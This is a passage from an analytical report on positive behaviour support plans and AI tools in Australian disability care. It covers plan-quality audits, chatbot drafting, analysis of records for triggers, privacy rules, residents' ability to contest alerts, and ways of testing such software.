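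However, only 33 of the 108 people in the training group received every element of PBS, and an independent assessor rated all the completed plans as weak. *Process evaluation of a randomised controlled trial of PBS-based staff training* (Bosco, Paulauskaite and colleagues, 2019) found that most of the trained staff never got the lighter caseload their managers had agreed to. They spent a median of half an hour per participant on direct contact or observation, and 2.3 hours on writing plans and study paperwork. Nearly half of the paid carers changed during the year, so many of those meant to carry out the plans had left.

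The National Elf Service's *Positive Behaviour Support*, a blog post, compares the trial to testing a pill that contains a third of its intended ingredients. The comparison is only partly fair, because the staff were volunteers with mentors and an administrator who phoned them every week, and ordinary services would probably find PBS even harder to deliver. The trial is good evidence against short courses for busy staff, but weak evidence about well-resourced specialist teams. An earlier pilot trial of one specialist team in England found improvements in hyperactivity and lethargy that lasted two years.

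The evidence on restraint itself is more limited. Hassiotis and colleagues describe a 2013 review, which concluded that PBS training reduced restrictive practices but did not improve residents' quality of life. None of the studies in the review was randomised or followed people for more than six months. The Commission cites a 2012 study in which better plans were associated with less restriction. That may be because good plans help staff find alternatives, or because homes already trying to reduce restraint also write better plans.

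Later research has mostly looked at staff. *A systematic review of training methods to increase staff's knowledge* (Mahon, Walsh and colleagues, 2021) covered 18 studies and found that only describing PBS to staff did not reliably improve their knowledge, while combinations of training methods helped them carry out plans. *Exploration of Experiences of the Community Capacity Development Initiative* (Mullins, Scott and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 21 people in Ontario who had taken a PBS course. They reported feeling more confident and seeing benefits for the people they supported, but these were their own impressions.

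A more direct approach may work better for reducing chemical restraint. The Commission reports evidence that medication reviews, staff training and organisational policies can reduce the use of psychotropic drugs in people with neurodevelopmental disabilities. A home could arrange a medication review for Colin without waiting for a better plan.

### Whose behaviour should change?

PBS grew out of applied behaviour analysis, which uses rewards and other consequences to change behaviour. *Outcomes of an Intervention Programme for People With Intellectual Disabilities* describes how British psychologists took these techniques from institutions into community services in the 1980s, keeping the rewards but not the punishments. Many autistic people object to applied behaviour analysis because it can train them to hide distress or to seem less autistic. Some critics believe PBS can do the same,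 despite its kinder language.

An example in the Commission's guide shows how this could happen. The guide recommends replacing the vague label "non-compliant" with an observable description, such as a person slamming the bedroom door and yelling "go away" at staff. The new wording is clearer, but someone who shouts "go away" from his own bedroom has already told staff what he wants, and the obvious response is to leave.

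Defenders of PBS can reply that its rules forbid such misuse. The Commission tells practitioners never to target features of a person's disability, and to use behavioural techniques only to support learning or to address behaviour likely to cause harm or seriously reduce quality of life. *Challenging behaviour and learning disabilities* (2015), a guideline from NICE, England's national advisory body for health and care services, similarly recommends improving support and skills "rather than changing the person". But NICE's definition of behaviour that challenges includes repetitive movement and withdrawal, so a service could follow the guideline and still treat rocking as a problem to solve.

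Purple Orange's *Maximising beneficial outcomes from Positive Behaviour Support* supports PBS but argues that its use in the NDIS is too focused on compliance. It adds that respecting a person's choices is often all that staff need to do. Björne's *Restrictive practices in community services for people with intellectual disabilities* (2024) objects more broadly that managing behaviour through plans and authorisation may give services too little incentive to change. It argues that group homes need to become safe places with highly skilled support. If Colin's home has one worker for four men, she may be unable to follow even an excellent plan.

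These criticisms probably apply more to PBS as many homes practise it than to PBS as its advocates define it. AI software that helps practitioners write more plans faster will also help those who use plans to make residents compliant.

### What the audits measure

The Commission scores samples of plans on much the same scale as the assessor used in the English trial. The scale covers 12 elements, including triggers, replacement behaviours, teaching strategies and goals, each worth up to two points. A plan needs at least 13 of the 24 points to have much chance of changing anything, and at least 17 to count as good.

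In 2022, the NDIS Commission published an audit that rated over 80% of plans weak or underdeveloped. Of the 129 plans in the Commission's *Behaviour Support Plan Quality Snapshot 2026* (2026), 42% were weak, 32% underdeveloped, 20% good and 6% superior. The table combines these results with those in the Commission's *BSP Quality Snapshot 2025* (2025). A dash means that neither snapshot gives a figure.

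| | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average score out of 24 | – | 14.75 | 14.39 | 14.93 | 14.1 |
| Plans with evidence that the practitioner consulted the person | 32% | 40% | 58% | 79% | 83% |
| Plans with evidence that the person received information about intended restrictive practices | – | – | 25% | 42% | – |
| Plans with a strategy for phasing out restrictive practices | – | 56% | – | – | 79% |

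The Commission describes the scores as static, which is true of the averages, but the share of weak plans seems to have risen by at least 15 percentage points in a year. At most 27% of plans were weak in 2025, because 73% scored above 13. Both samples are small, but chance would not usually produce a change this large.

The share of plans with no documented evidence of consultation fell from more than two-thirds in 2022 to 17% in 2026. In the definitions the Commission uses, however, consultation only means that the practitioner asks the person for information and then writes the plan herself. Co-production goes further, because the person helps to develop the content. In 2025 most plans still lacked evidence that the person had received information about the restrictive practices in them, although the law requires practitioners to provide this information.

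Flinders University's *Informal supporters share experiences of NDIS behaviour support practitioners* reports a survey of 123 relatives and other unpaid supporters. They had relatively little confidence that NDIS participants helped to set goals or that plans reflected what participants valued. Some thought practitioners focused on compliance instead of outcomes. These are supporters' impressions, and people with bad experiences may have been more likely to answer, but the responses suggest that a plan can document consultation without reflecting much about the person.

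### Teaching practitioners to write better plans

Researchers at Flinders University, the University of Melbourne and the University of Queensland have built an AI-supported learning system with funding from the Commission. According to the University of Melbourne's *New AI tool to help practitioners deliver high-quality support*, the system identifies which key elements a plan contains or lacks and directs the practitioner to relevant training material. This feedback could be especially useful to new practitioners without an experienced supervisor. Thousands of practitioners can use the system at the same time. Guardian Australia's *Experts hope AI tool can cut use of restraints and seclusion* (2024) reports that the researchers hope the system will reduce restraint.

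The university's announcement includes no evaluation of whether the system improves plans or reduces restraint. Average scores in the national audits have not risen since 2024, but the published results do not separate practitioners who used the system from those who did not. In the 2025 snapshot, plans on the Commission's template scored higher than others. This may be because conscientious practitioners are more likely to use the template. But if its headings explain part of the difference, AI may add less than its developers hope.

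A bigger difficulty is that a plan can be complete and still be wrong. Suppose Colin's plan describes his blows precisely, identifies brushing as the trigger and escape as the function, teaches him to ask for a break, and sets a goal of two minutes of calm brushing by June. It could score close to full marks on the 12 elements while leaving his toothache untreated. None of the elements covers whether a dentist has seen him or whether he accepts the plan. The University of Queensland's *Positive Behaviour Support Plan Quality* describes a newer scale with items on whether a plan is acceptable and accessible, but these are optional, more subjective, and would be harder for software to judge from the text.

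### Drafting plans with a chatbot

Able Australia's *Positive Behaviour Support*, a provider's description of its services, lists 20 to 25 hours for an assessment and interim plan, and another 35 to 40 for a comprehensive one. A chatbot could reduce the writing time by organising notes, suggesting strategies or putting technical language into plain English. Colin's plan would probably improve if his practitioner spent ten saved hours with him and his night staff. If her employer gave her another client to fill those hours, the plan might be better written, but she wouldn't know Colin any better.

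A chatbot can also supply general knowledge that a practitioner lacks. If she asked why a man who speaks little might hit out when someone brushes one side of his mouth, the answer would very likely include dental pain. That one-sentence question could help Colin more than a complete draft of his plan, provided she then books him a dental appointment.

If she asks for a complete draft, the chatbot may fill gaps in her notes with advice that is common in other plans. For example, it might recommend quiet music when Colin is upset, though nobody has asked him about music and he may hate it in the bathroom. The worker reading the plan can't tell which sentences come from weeks of observation and which are plausible guesses.

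The same problem affects evidence of consultation. A chatbot can easily write that Colin "took part in developing this plan with the help of visual supports". If nobody checks, an auditor who reads only the plan could count that sentence as evidence. The share of plans that record consultation might then keep rising while practitioners spend less time with the people the plans are for. To find out whether Colin was consulted, an auditor would need to see dated meeting notes or speak to his staff.

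A draft cannot include Colin's own account unless someone has already obtained it. He might give it by choosing between two toothbrushes, pushing away a photo of a particular worker, or putting a hand to his cheek. The University of Queensland (2026) describes The Right Direction, a website its researchers helped to develop to include people in their own behaviour support. Resources like this help practitioners ask Colin for his account, but practitioners still need time to sit with him.

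### Searching records for triggers

Software may help more with the assessment than with writing the plan. Staff usually notice a trigger that comes just before a blow, but setting events can happen days earlier, on someone else's shift. The research on daily records linked bowel problems to residents' bad days, a connection that a program could find even if a tired worker missed it. A program could also show that Colin's worst mornings follow nights when he was awake at 2 a.m.

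The danger is that the software will find patterns that aren't there. Suppose it checks 100 possible triggers, such as weather, meals, visitors and the names on the roster, against Colin's 12 episodes in a month. Even if none of them is related to his behaviour, about five, perhaps including his brother's visits, will look significant at the usual 5% threshold. Staff should therefore investigate each match before adding it to the plan.

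Real patterns can also mislead. If Colin hits one worker far more often than the others, she may be rough with him, or she may just be the one who brushes his teeth in the evening, when his tooth hurts most. The records alone may not show which explanation is right. The practitioner could ask another worker to take over the evenings for a fortnight, or observe the first worker in person.

Records are also a poor guide to function, because the practitioner needs to know what happened after each blow to work out what Colin gains or escapes. A wristband doesn't record that, and an entry such as "staff redirected him" doesn't show whether the brushing stopped. The Commission's guide also requires triggers to be observable events, not internal states such as anxiety. A stress reading may help the practitioner decide when to look, but she still has to find out what happened in the room.

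Software can also draw attention to the wrong behaviour. In the New York classroom study, most of the labelled episodes were repetitive movements such as jumping. A practitioner who used that model's output in an assessment could end up with a plan to reduce jumping, even though it may be harmless and a feature of the person's disability.

### Can a de-identified plan be personal?

The NDIS Commission does not endorse or approve AI tools for developing or reviewing behaviour support plans, but providers may use them if they meet their legal obligations (*Use of artificial intelligence in the development of behaviour support plans*, February 2026). The Commission expects providers to de-identify all information and not to disclose any participant's personal information to an AI system. The guide published in April extends this position to assessments.

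The Commission is concerned about inaccurate content, advice developed without the participant, and decisions made without clinical judgement. It is also concerned that companies may store personal information overseas or use it in ways providers cannot see. A provider that enters sensitive details into a service such as ChatGPT without safeguards may breach the NDIS Code of Conduct.

Deleting Colin's name is not enough to de-identify his plan. Under Australian privacy law, information is de-identified only when it is no longer about someone who is reasonably identifiable. Anyone who had worked in the home would recognise a man of 44 who says six or seven words, lives with three other men in Tasmania, swims on Saturdays and hits people who brush his left teeth. The company that runs the chatbot might not recognise him, but it may be able to see which provider the account belongs to.

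The practitioner could remove Colin's age, state, housemates and swimming from what they give the chatbot. That would leave only an adult with an intellectual disability who hits staff during toothbrushing, and the chatbot could only write a plan for anyone who fits that description. The details that identify Colin are largely the ones needed to tailor the plan to him. Removing them also limits one of the more promising uses of a chatbot, which is rewriting a finished plan so that he or his family could follow it.

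The rule is even harder to apply to a search for triggers. The statement refers to "AI systems" and makes no exception for software on a provider's own secure server. Read literally, it would stop a practitioner from using AI to analyse Colin's identifiable notes when assessing him. Replacing his name with a number would not help much, because months of records of his sleep, bowel movements and family visits could still identify him. Yet the statement covers only plans and assessments, so a home that used AI to analyse the same notes and send alerts to staff would apparently fall outside it, although privacy law would still apply. This seems the wrong way round, because a worker may have only seconds to check an alert, whereas a practitioner has weeks to check a pattern.

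The Commission's own text-analysis tools process information in a secure environment, and the Commission could allow providers to do something similar under strict conditions. Until it does, the safest course is for the practitioner to use AI to answer general questions and to check a de-identified draft for missing parts. She can then add Colin's details herself, in a document that the AI system never receives. The plan can still be personal, but only if she has learned enough about him to fill it in.

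## How can a resident who cannot easily object contest the system's judgement?

A practitioner who has spent weeks with Colin may notice that the software is wrong about him. Colin has more at stake but far fewer ways to object. Suppose he would have been calm at the pool on the Saturday when an agency worker responded to an alert by cancelling his swimming and sedating him. To contest the alert, he would have to know that software was involved and understand what it claimed about him. Someone would have to hear his side, and that person, or another within reach, would need the power to change what happens. He would also have to be safe from reprisal.

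### The obstacles between Colin and a remedy

Colin can see the wristband, but he has no reason to connect it with a locked kitchen. Even professionals find it hard to tell where organisations use such software. The Office of the Australian Information Commissioner, the national privacy regulator, reviewed what 23 government agencies that the law allows to automate decisions had published. *Automated decision making and public reporting under the Freedom of Information Act* found that only 17% had disclosed doing so in the information they must publish. Another 9% probably automated decisions without disclosing it, and the reviewers couldn't tell for the remaining 74%. Unlike these agencies, a group home has no legal duty to publish such information.

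Colin needs to know that swimming is cancelled because staff think he may get upset, and a few pictures might explain that. He doesn't need to understand the calculation. The agency worker may not be able to tell him anything more, since the alert didn't include a reason.

He might respond that afternoon by fetching his towel and standing at the front door. The software has no place to record that as disagreement. If he starts banging on the door, a worker will probably log it as an outburst instead of an objection.

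The alert also expires at four o'clock, while a complaint may take weeks, so only the worker on shift can correct it in time. A complaint can address the pattern, such as six cancelled trips in two months, but it has to reach someone who controls the cause. The manager can change the instructions in Colin's plan, but the threshold may be a setting that only the software company can alter, and the old incident reports belong to the provider.

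Colin also depends on the staff he would be complaining about to help him wash and eat in the evening. Australian rules require providers to protect people who complain from adverse consequences, but an investigator could find no trace of a worker coming a little more slowly or no longer suggesting outings. His family may worry that the provider will say it cannot support him and that he will lose his home.

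### Consent, capacity and support

Ideally, residents would have a real chance to refuse the software before the home switched it on. Consent is valid only if the person understands what they are agreeing to and is free to say no. Capacity is the ability to make a particular decision at a particular time. Under the Mental Capacity Act in England and Wales, people lack it if an impairment of the mind or brain leaves them unable to understand the relevant information, retain it, weigh it up or communicate a choice by any means.

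Capacity depends on the decision, so Colin may be able to consent to some parts of monitoring and not others. He can probably decide whether he wants to wear a wrist strap in the bath, but he is unlikely to be able to weigh up a company storing thousands of scores about him for years. A home that asks him only about the strap does not have his consent to the scoring, to sharing the scores with his next home, or to using them as grounds for cancelling a trip.

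If someone cannot make a decision, a guardian, relative or court may make it for them, which lawyers call substitute decision-making. The decision can depend on the standard they apply. A guardian deciding by Colin's best interests might approve the wristband because it could prevent a blow, while one deciding by what Colin would choose would have to look at how he reacts to it, and might refuse.

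Supported decision-making means helping a person understand, decide and communicate, instead of deciding for them. A supporter could let Colin handle the band, wear it for an afternoon and then choose between a tray with the band on it and an empty one. The supporter would repeat the offer on other days and swap the trays around, because people with intellectual disability often agree with whatever a questioner seems to want. It would help if the supporter did not work for the provider, because the provider has already paid for the software.

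Australia's royal commission on the abuse of disabled people recommended that practice standards reflect each participant's entitlement to support with everyday decisions and right to choose their own supporter. In its response, published with the recommendations in *Volume 10, Disability services*, the Victorian Government simply notes these as matters for the Commonwealth. The right to choose a supporter is especially relevant here because otherwise the person who interprets Colin's choice about the wristband will usually be the one who gets the alerts.

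### Does the UN convention rule out deciding for someone?

Article 12 of the UN Convention on the Rights of Persons with Disabilities recognises that disabled people have legal capacity on an equal basis with others. Legal capacity is the standing to hold rights and make decisions that the law respects, which is different from the mental ability that a capacity test measures. The article also requires states to provide support and to have safeguards that respect a person's "rights, will and preferences". It doesn't mention substitute decision-making, and people have argued about the omission since the Convention was adopted.

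In its first General Comment, in 2014, the UN committee that monitors the convention called on states to abolish systems of substitute decision-making, and said that adding support alongside them was not enough. Under the Comment, if serious efforts fail to establish what a person wants, others must act on the best interpretation of the person's will and preferences, never on what they think would be good for the person.

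Australia disagrees with the committee's reading. When it ratified the convention in 2008, it declared its understanding that the convention allows substitute decisions that are necessary, a last resort and subject to safeguards. Melvyn Freeman and other mental health specialists argued in *The Lancet Psychiatry* in 2015 that the committee's reading could damage people's health or lead to their deaths, for instance by preventing the treatment of someone too ill to recognise the danger. The committee's defenders answer that guardians and doctors have always described their decisions as a last resort, and that exceptions made for rare emergencies tend to become routine.

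The two sides may be closer in practice than they sound, because somebody still has to interpret what a person with very few words wants, and can easily conclude that Colin "would want" whatever suits the home. But they differ on what counts as a reason. Under the committee's approach, "he is calmer when he wears it" matters only as a sign of what Colin wants, whereas a guardian applying a best-interests test could rely on it even if Colin plainly hated the band.

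Most behaviour monitoring doesn't require settling the dispute. Nobody is likely to die because Colin refuses a stress sensor, so it is hard to argue that overriding him is necessary. A harder case is a man with severe epilepsy who keeps pulling a seizure alarm off his bed. Under the committee's approach, staff would look for another kind of alarm or arrange for someone to sleep nearby. Under Australia's position, staff would also have to try those things, but if they failed, a guardian could insist on the alarm.

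### Taking off the wristband

If Colin pulls the band off and throws it behind the sofa, staff should treat that as evidence that he objects. Researchers have mostly treated such behaviour as a technical problem, and have either excluded young people who could not tolerate a wristband or gradually got them used to it. Getting someone used to a band can be kind, because people who dislike any new texture may be happy with it after a week, but it can also teach someone that refusing is pointless. To tell the difference, staff would need to check whether he loses anything he enjoys when he takes the band off, and whether he can still take it off easily, because a clasp he can't undo would remove his clearest way of saying no.

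Colin would have a firmer right to refuse the wristband in a research study than in his ordinary care. In England and Wales, researchers must generally not do anything to which an adult who lacks capacity appears to object, including by showing signs of resistance, unless it is meant to protect that person from harm or pain. Dutch law similarly bars medical research on people who cannot consent if they resist. No equivalent rule applies when a care home in England puts the wristband on a resident as part of ordinary care. Staff must consider the resident's wishes and feelings when judging his best interests, but may then decide that he should wear it.

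Colin may remove his band because he objects to it, because it itches, or because he takes off his watch, his socks and everything else before bed. Staff should record when he removes it, what was happening and whether he accepts it again when someone offers it without pressing him. If he takes it off nine times in a fortnight, eight of them during the evening wash, a looser strap or leaving it off in the evening might be enough. If he takes it off whenever he notices it, the home should stop using it.

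Staff who are unsure whether a resident objects to wearing the band should assume that he does. If they are wrong, they lose only a weak signal, whereas wrongly assuming that he accepts it means forcing it on him every morning. Even if he keeps the band on, that does not show that he agrees to the scoring. Software that reads notes gives him nothing to take off, so somebody else has to raise the objection.

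### Who can speak for him?

The people who understand Colin best often have the most reason to interpret him in ways that suit them. His regular worker knows that turning his head away means "stop", but she also has to get four men washed by nine, and she may have been the one who cancelled the swimming.

Colin's brother has known him longest and is not under the time pressure of a shift. But relatives may want a camera or a sensor for their own peace of mind, and they may avoid complaining about a home that took years to find. A guardian has legal authority that a brother may lack, but a guardian who is a public official with many clients may rarely meet Colin and may have to rely on reports from the provider whose software is in question.

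An independent advocate works for the resident alone and has no stake in the home. But an advocate who visits for an hour cannot learn what Colin's sounds mean, and the funding may be temporary, as in AR's case. Australia's royal commission recommended a programme to connect people in supported accommodation with advocacy organisations, which would contact them periodically instead of waiting for a complaint. Regular contact would suit residents who don't know about an alert, since they won't call anyone about it.

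Some Australian states appoint official visitors, who can inspect homes and ask difficult questions. They can usually report a problem but not order anyone to fix it, and software is hard to spot on a walk through the house unless they ask to see it.

Colin would probably do best with two representatives, one who understands his signs and an advocate who is independent of the provider. His swimming companion could explain that fetching the towel means he wants to go swimming, and the advocate could ask why nobody acted on it. If they disagree, the home should record both interpretations.

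### What the law offers on a Saturday afternoon

Most rules on automated decisions were written with loans, benefits and job applications in mind, but nobody signs a decision when a resident's swimming is cancelled. The table compares what each route for contesting a judgement offers and whether it would cover what happened to Colin that afternoon if he lived where it applies.

| Route | In force | What it offers | Does it reach the cancelled swim? |
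|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Privacy Act, new duty | 10 December 2026 | A description in the provider's privacy policy | Perhaps, but only as a line in the policy |
| Western Australia's privacy principle on automated decisions | 1 July 2026 | Notice, information on request and a way to ask for human intervention | Only if the law covers the home and the decision is significant |
| EU General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) | 2018 | Access and correction; for some automated decisions, human intervention and a right to contest | Access yes; a right to contest only in extreme cases |
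| EU AI Act | In stages from February 2025; most high-risk duties from December 2027 | Notice of emotion recognition; later, human oversight and explanation | Notice yes; explanation only if the effect is significant |
| UK data protection law | Revised rules from February 2026 | Much like the GDPR, with looser limits on automated decisions | Rarely, because a worker makes the decision |
| US Medicaid rules for provider-run community homes | Compliance due by March 2023 | Limits on a resident's control of his schedule need an assessed need and informed consent | Possibly, if cancelling becomes a habit |

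The Australian duty can cover a program that only guides a human or recommends a course of action to them. OAIC's *Automated Decision-Making Transparency Obligation (APP 1) Issues Paper* (2026) sets out three conditions. An organisation must have arranged for a computer program to make a decision, or to do something "substantially and directly related" to making one. The decision must be one that could reasonably be expected to significantly affect someone's rights or interests. And the program must use that person's information. The duty covers decisions from 10 December even if the organisation set up the program years earlier, according to OAIC's *APP 1 Open and transparent management of personal information* (2025).

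An alert that guides a worker towards a sedative could plausibly meet all three conditions, but a single missed swim probably would not. Even when the conditions are met, the provider would only have to list in its privacy policy the kinds of information its programs use and the kinds of decisions they make or help to make. The OAIC acknowledges that this gives people no right to contest a decision, ask for information about it or be notified of it. Providers with an annual turnover of $3 million or less may fall outside the Privacy Act, though some small organisations are covered.

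*Automated decision making transparency* (2026), by the law firm Allens, explains that disclosure is meant to equip people to use other laws, such as those on discrimination. That may work for someone who reads a privacy policy, suspects unfairness and rings a lawyer, but Colin needs another person for each of those steps. In People with Disability Australia's *Consultation for Guidance on Transparency in Automated Decision Making* (2026), several disability organisations told the regulator that its consultation had left out critical issues. The final guidance came out on 30 September, according to OAIC's *New resources on transparency for use of AI and automated decision-making* (2026).

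Older parts of the Privacy Act may be more useful. People can ask an organisation for the personal information it holds about them and ask it to correct mistakes. If it refuses, they can have it attach a statement that they dispute the information. Colin's brother, acting with the proper authority, could use the right to correction to get "assault" amended to "hit out while in pain from an abscess". The correction would come too late to help with last Saturday, but it could change Colin's scores for years.

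On paper, the GDPR goes further, giving people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing that have legal or similarly significant effects. Where such decisions are allowed, people can usually demand human intervention, put their own view and contest the result. The rule would not normally apply if a worker read an alert and decided to cancel swimming. However, in a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that a score can be an automated decision if the recipient draws strongly on it. If a home's staff followed nearly every alert, a lawyer could argue that the alerts were automated decisions. The lawyer would still have to show that the effect was significant, which would be easy for repeated sedation but hard for one cancelled swim.

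Consent may not protect an EU resident either. Data about Colin's pulse and distress would probably count as health data under the GDPR, which lets organisations process such data without explicit consent when this is necessary for providing health or social care.

Since February 2025, the EU AI Act has banned systems that infer emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as a pulse, face or voice, in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. It does not ban their use on care home residents. A sensor that inferred stress in both Colin and his worker would therefore be unlawful for the worker, unless an exception applied, but lawful for Colin, even though the worker can resign and Colin can't leave.

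Since August 2026, the EU AI Act has required organisations that use emotion recognition to inform the people exposed to it. The Act also classes these systems as high-risk, which brings duties on testing, record-keeping and human oversight. In May, EU lawmakers agreed to postpone those duties from August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The Act's right to an explanation depends on the same classification, so it may be of little use before then. The Act's preamble excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue from emotion recognition, so a vendor may say that its band measures only physical arousal. Software that reads staff notes isn't emotion recognition under the Act, because it uses no biometric data.

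In the UK, care law is probably the more promising route. The Court of Protection, which decides matters for people who lack capacity, can rule on whether wearing a monitor is in someone's best interests. If a council arranged or pays for the care, a resident can also bring a claim against the provider under the Human Rights Act for interference with private life. In either case, someone has to be willing to start proceedings.

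The American Medicaid rule on assessed needs fits Colin's case most closely, because it also protects residents' control over their own schedules and activities. A provider that wants to limit this control must document the need, set a time limit, get informed consent and show that it tried less intrusive methods. If cancelled outings became routine, a risk score on a phone would not be enough to justify them. Every state also has a protection and advocacy agency, which federal law allows to enter facilities, investigate abuse and go to court. These agencies have the strongest powers of any outsider who might speak for Colin, though each covers a whole state.

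### The NDIS budget that staff cannot change

The usefulness of even a legal right to human review depends on what the reviewer can do. The clearest recent example concerns funding rather than behaviour. The agency that runs the NDIS plans to set participants' budgets with an assessment tool called I-CAN (Instrument for the Classification and Assessment of Support Needs). An assessor holds a structured conversation with the participant and completes a questionnaire about their circumstances. The participant checks the information, and a computer program then generates the budget.

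*NDIS plans will be computer-generated, with human involvement dramatically cut* (Lyons, 2025) reports on an internal briefing about the new system. Managers said that officials called delegates would accept an assessment or ask for a new one, but could not alter the budget. The tribunal that hears appeals can currently change a participant's plan itself. Under the new system, according to legal advice a manager described, the tribunal could only tell the agency to reassess the person. In the year to June 2025, people brought 7,132 appeals to the tribunal, and the agency's decision changed in 73% of them.

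The agency replied that this is "not an automated system", because trained assessors carry out the assessments. Assessors do produce the inputs, but the objection is about whether anyone can depart from the output. The agency also argues that the tool will make budgets more consistent and spare people the expense of collecting medical reports. This is a serious point for someone like Colin, because a system that relies on discretion tends to favour participants with articulate relatives and good paperwork. A formula might treat him better if it measured his needs correctly.

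Critics doubt that it would. In *I-CANnot. Is the computer algo replacing the clinician up to the task?*, Weisenberger (2026) describes a Senate submission from an independent researcher who argued that nobody had properly validated the tool. UNSW Disability Innovation Institute's *Did we learn nothing from robodebt?* accepts that human decisions about disabled people are often biased, but warns that if an assessment misses something, the person will suffer the consequences. Robodebt was an automated Australian scheme that raised unlawful welfare debts. Andrew Wilkie, a federal MP, pointed out that the royal commission into the scheme had recommended more oversight of automated decisions.

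Twelve disability organisations argue in a joint statement, People with Disability Australia's *Disability representative organisations call for transparency on ‘Computer-Generated NDIS Plans’*, that people cannot meaningfully challenge a decision if they can't see how it was made, and that the barriers are higher for people with intellectual disability or without an advocate. Under a law passed in August 2026, only participants, their formally appointed nominees and children's representatives can now ask for a reassessment before the scheduled date, so an advocate who sees that Colin's budget is wrong cannot make that request in her own name (NDIS, 2026). The agency has 90 days to decide whether to do a requested reassessment.

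The new planning was due to begin in mid-2026. abilityNEWS's *AI in the NDIS*, a commentary on an industry summit, gives the start as April 2027, although its timeline still lists July 2026. It also finds that the agency has not given a satisfactory answer on whether a delegate can change the number.

The commentary suggests asking whether the reviewer could have reached a different conclusion, which is a better test than whether a human was involved. A reviewer needs the information, authority and time to disagree, and there should be a record that she considered doing so. The delegate in the briefing fails this test because she lacks the authority to disagree, however careful she is. In 2016, a US federal court reached a similar view of a budget tool for Idaho adults with developmental disabilities, finding it unreliable and participants without a fair way to challenge its results.

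The agency worker in Colin's home fails for other reasons. She was entitled to ignore the alert and take him swimming, but she did not know his habits or have time to sit with him, and the app probably recorded only that she had opened the message. A regular worker with the same phone might pass on a quiet day.

A complaint to the manager could fail in the same way as an appeal over a budget. Suppose Colin's brother argues that the risk score is wrong, and the manager asks the software company to recalculate it. The new score will be based on the same fourteen "assaults" and will be much the same. For the complaint to succeed, the manager would need the power to correct those reports, overrule the score or switch off the alerts, and would then have to make sure that two workers were on shift the next Saturday at three.

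## How should such a system be tested and limited?

Colin's brother can complain about a cancelled swim only after Colin has missed it, so the home should find out what effect the alerts have before it relies on them. It could start by stating what the software is for and trying something simpler. If that isn't enough, it could run the software for a while without showing staff the output, then compare homes that use it with similar homes that don't. The main thing to test is whether staff restrict residents less in the homes that use it.

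A South Australian pilot in aged care, not disability care, shows how disruptive it can be to find problems late. Cameras with AI software were used to detect falls, screams, calls for help and residents who needed assistance, and an off-site centre phoned staff about each detection (Crikey, 2022). The health department and the two sites had expected about 10 false alerts a day but got about three times as many, more than 12,000 in a year (iTnews, *South Australia's aged care AI trial produced 12,000 false alarms*). Many occurred when workers crouched to help a resident move and the software classed this as a fall.

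By the final months, staff could no longer respond to every alert, and they missed at least one real fall. The evaluators found no evidence that the AI had made care better or worse, according to InnovationAus' *'Botched' aged care AI camera trial generates 12,000 false alerts*. The pilot cost $839,564, and calibration alone took four months, according to the Parliament of South Australia's *Aged-Care CCTV Trial* (2022). A few weeks of testing without phone calls would probably have exposed the crouching problem.

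### A purpose, and something simpler first

"Improving safety" is too vague a purpose, because a provider could claim that almost any result met it. The home could test a more specific purpose, such as helping staff find out what upsets Colin in the evenings so that they restrain and sedate him less. If the real purpose is to cut a night shift, the provider should write that down so that his brother and advocate can object.

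The home should then try the least intrusive method that might work. *Evidence Matters* (Dowse, 2022), a guide based on the work of an Australian provider, describes Nathan, who bit his hand when distressed and wore a splint, a form of mechanical restraint. Staff records showed that he bit himself only around the times he left home or came back. Staff began using the splint only at those times and planned to phase it out further.

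Ellie, another resident in the guide, had moved from a large institution and was injuring staff. Two workers reported more incidents than the others, and reviewers wondered whether they were handling her badly. Observation showed that they reported more because they worked with her most. The reviewers also found that her behaviour support plan and communication plan gave conflicting instructions, and that three of her medicines caused a dry mouth, which might explain why she kept pouring drinks. After staff fixed these problems and several smaller ones, incidents became very rare.

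Providers tend to publish their successes, so these examples show what an ordinary review can find but not how often it works. Still, a home that hasn't done such a review has no good reason to put a sensor on anyone. If Colin stops hitting people after he sees a dentist, the home can end the test.

### Running the software silently

In a silent trial, the software scores residents as it would in normal use, but nobody caring for them sees the scores. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* defines such a trial as testing in the intended setting without affecting care. Adelaide University's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine* (2026) reports that there are no clear guidelines for these trials and that practice varies hugely. A provider would therefore have to set its own rules before starting one.

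Observers who don't work for the provider and can't see the scores should watch Colin during randomly chosen hours, including calm ones. They would note when he seems distressed, what happened beforehand and how staff responded. Colin should be able to send an observer away, because being watched by a stranger is also intrusive. To avoid data leakage, the trial should cover only weeks after the developers finished training the model.

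The home also needs to keep testing until observers have seen enough episodes to estimate recall. If Colin hits out 12 times a month and observers cover a quarter of his waking hours for three months, they will see about nine episodes. If the software catches seven of them, its true recall could plausibly be between 45% and 94%. With full coverage, observers would see 36 episodes, and if the software caught 27 of them, the range would narrow to between 59% and 86%. For a housemate who hits out once a month, three months of observation would show almost nothing about recall, but would still show how often the software raises false alarms.

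Before the trial starts, the workers who would receive the alerts should agree on the maximum number of false alerts they could handle in a day. If the software exceeds that number, the home should not switch the alerts on. South Australia's pilot also had an expected number, but the phone calls continued after the actual number reached three times that.

A silent trial, in which staff do not see the alerts, is also the best chance to separate correct warnings from false alarms, because staff who respond to an alert may change what happens next. But it cannot show whether staff would respond to an alert with a painkiller or a sedative.

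### What the software has to beat

Some programmes reduce restriction without any AI. The NDIS Commission's *Evidence Matters* (2024) reviewed 15 studies of organisation-wide programmes, covering 1,010 people with intellectual or developmental disabilities and 690 staff. The most promising was mindfulness-based positive behaviour support, which trains staff in meditation and positive behaviour support for up to seven eight-hour days. Five studies of it, two of them randomised, covered 169 people with disability and reported less use of restraint, including chemical restraint, and fewer injuries to staff and other residents.

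Ordinary PBS training had mixed results. Training staff to see behaviour from the resident's point of view did not reduce restrictive practices in either of two studies. Most of the 15 studies lasted less than six months and involved adults with mild or moderate intellectual disability, so their findings may not apply to someone with as few words as Colin.

Stronger evidence comes from psychiatric wards. *Reducing conflict and containment rates on acute psychiatric wards* (Bowers, James and colleagues, 2015) randomised 31 English wards to one of two packages. One contained ten simple changes to how staff treat patients, such as saying something good about each patient at handover, talking through bad news promptly and keeping a box of calming objects for agitated patients. The other aimed to improve staff health, with pedometer competitions and healthy snacks. The researchers told both groups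 to expect less conflict, so that expectations alone would not favour either package.

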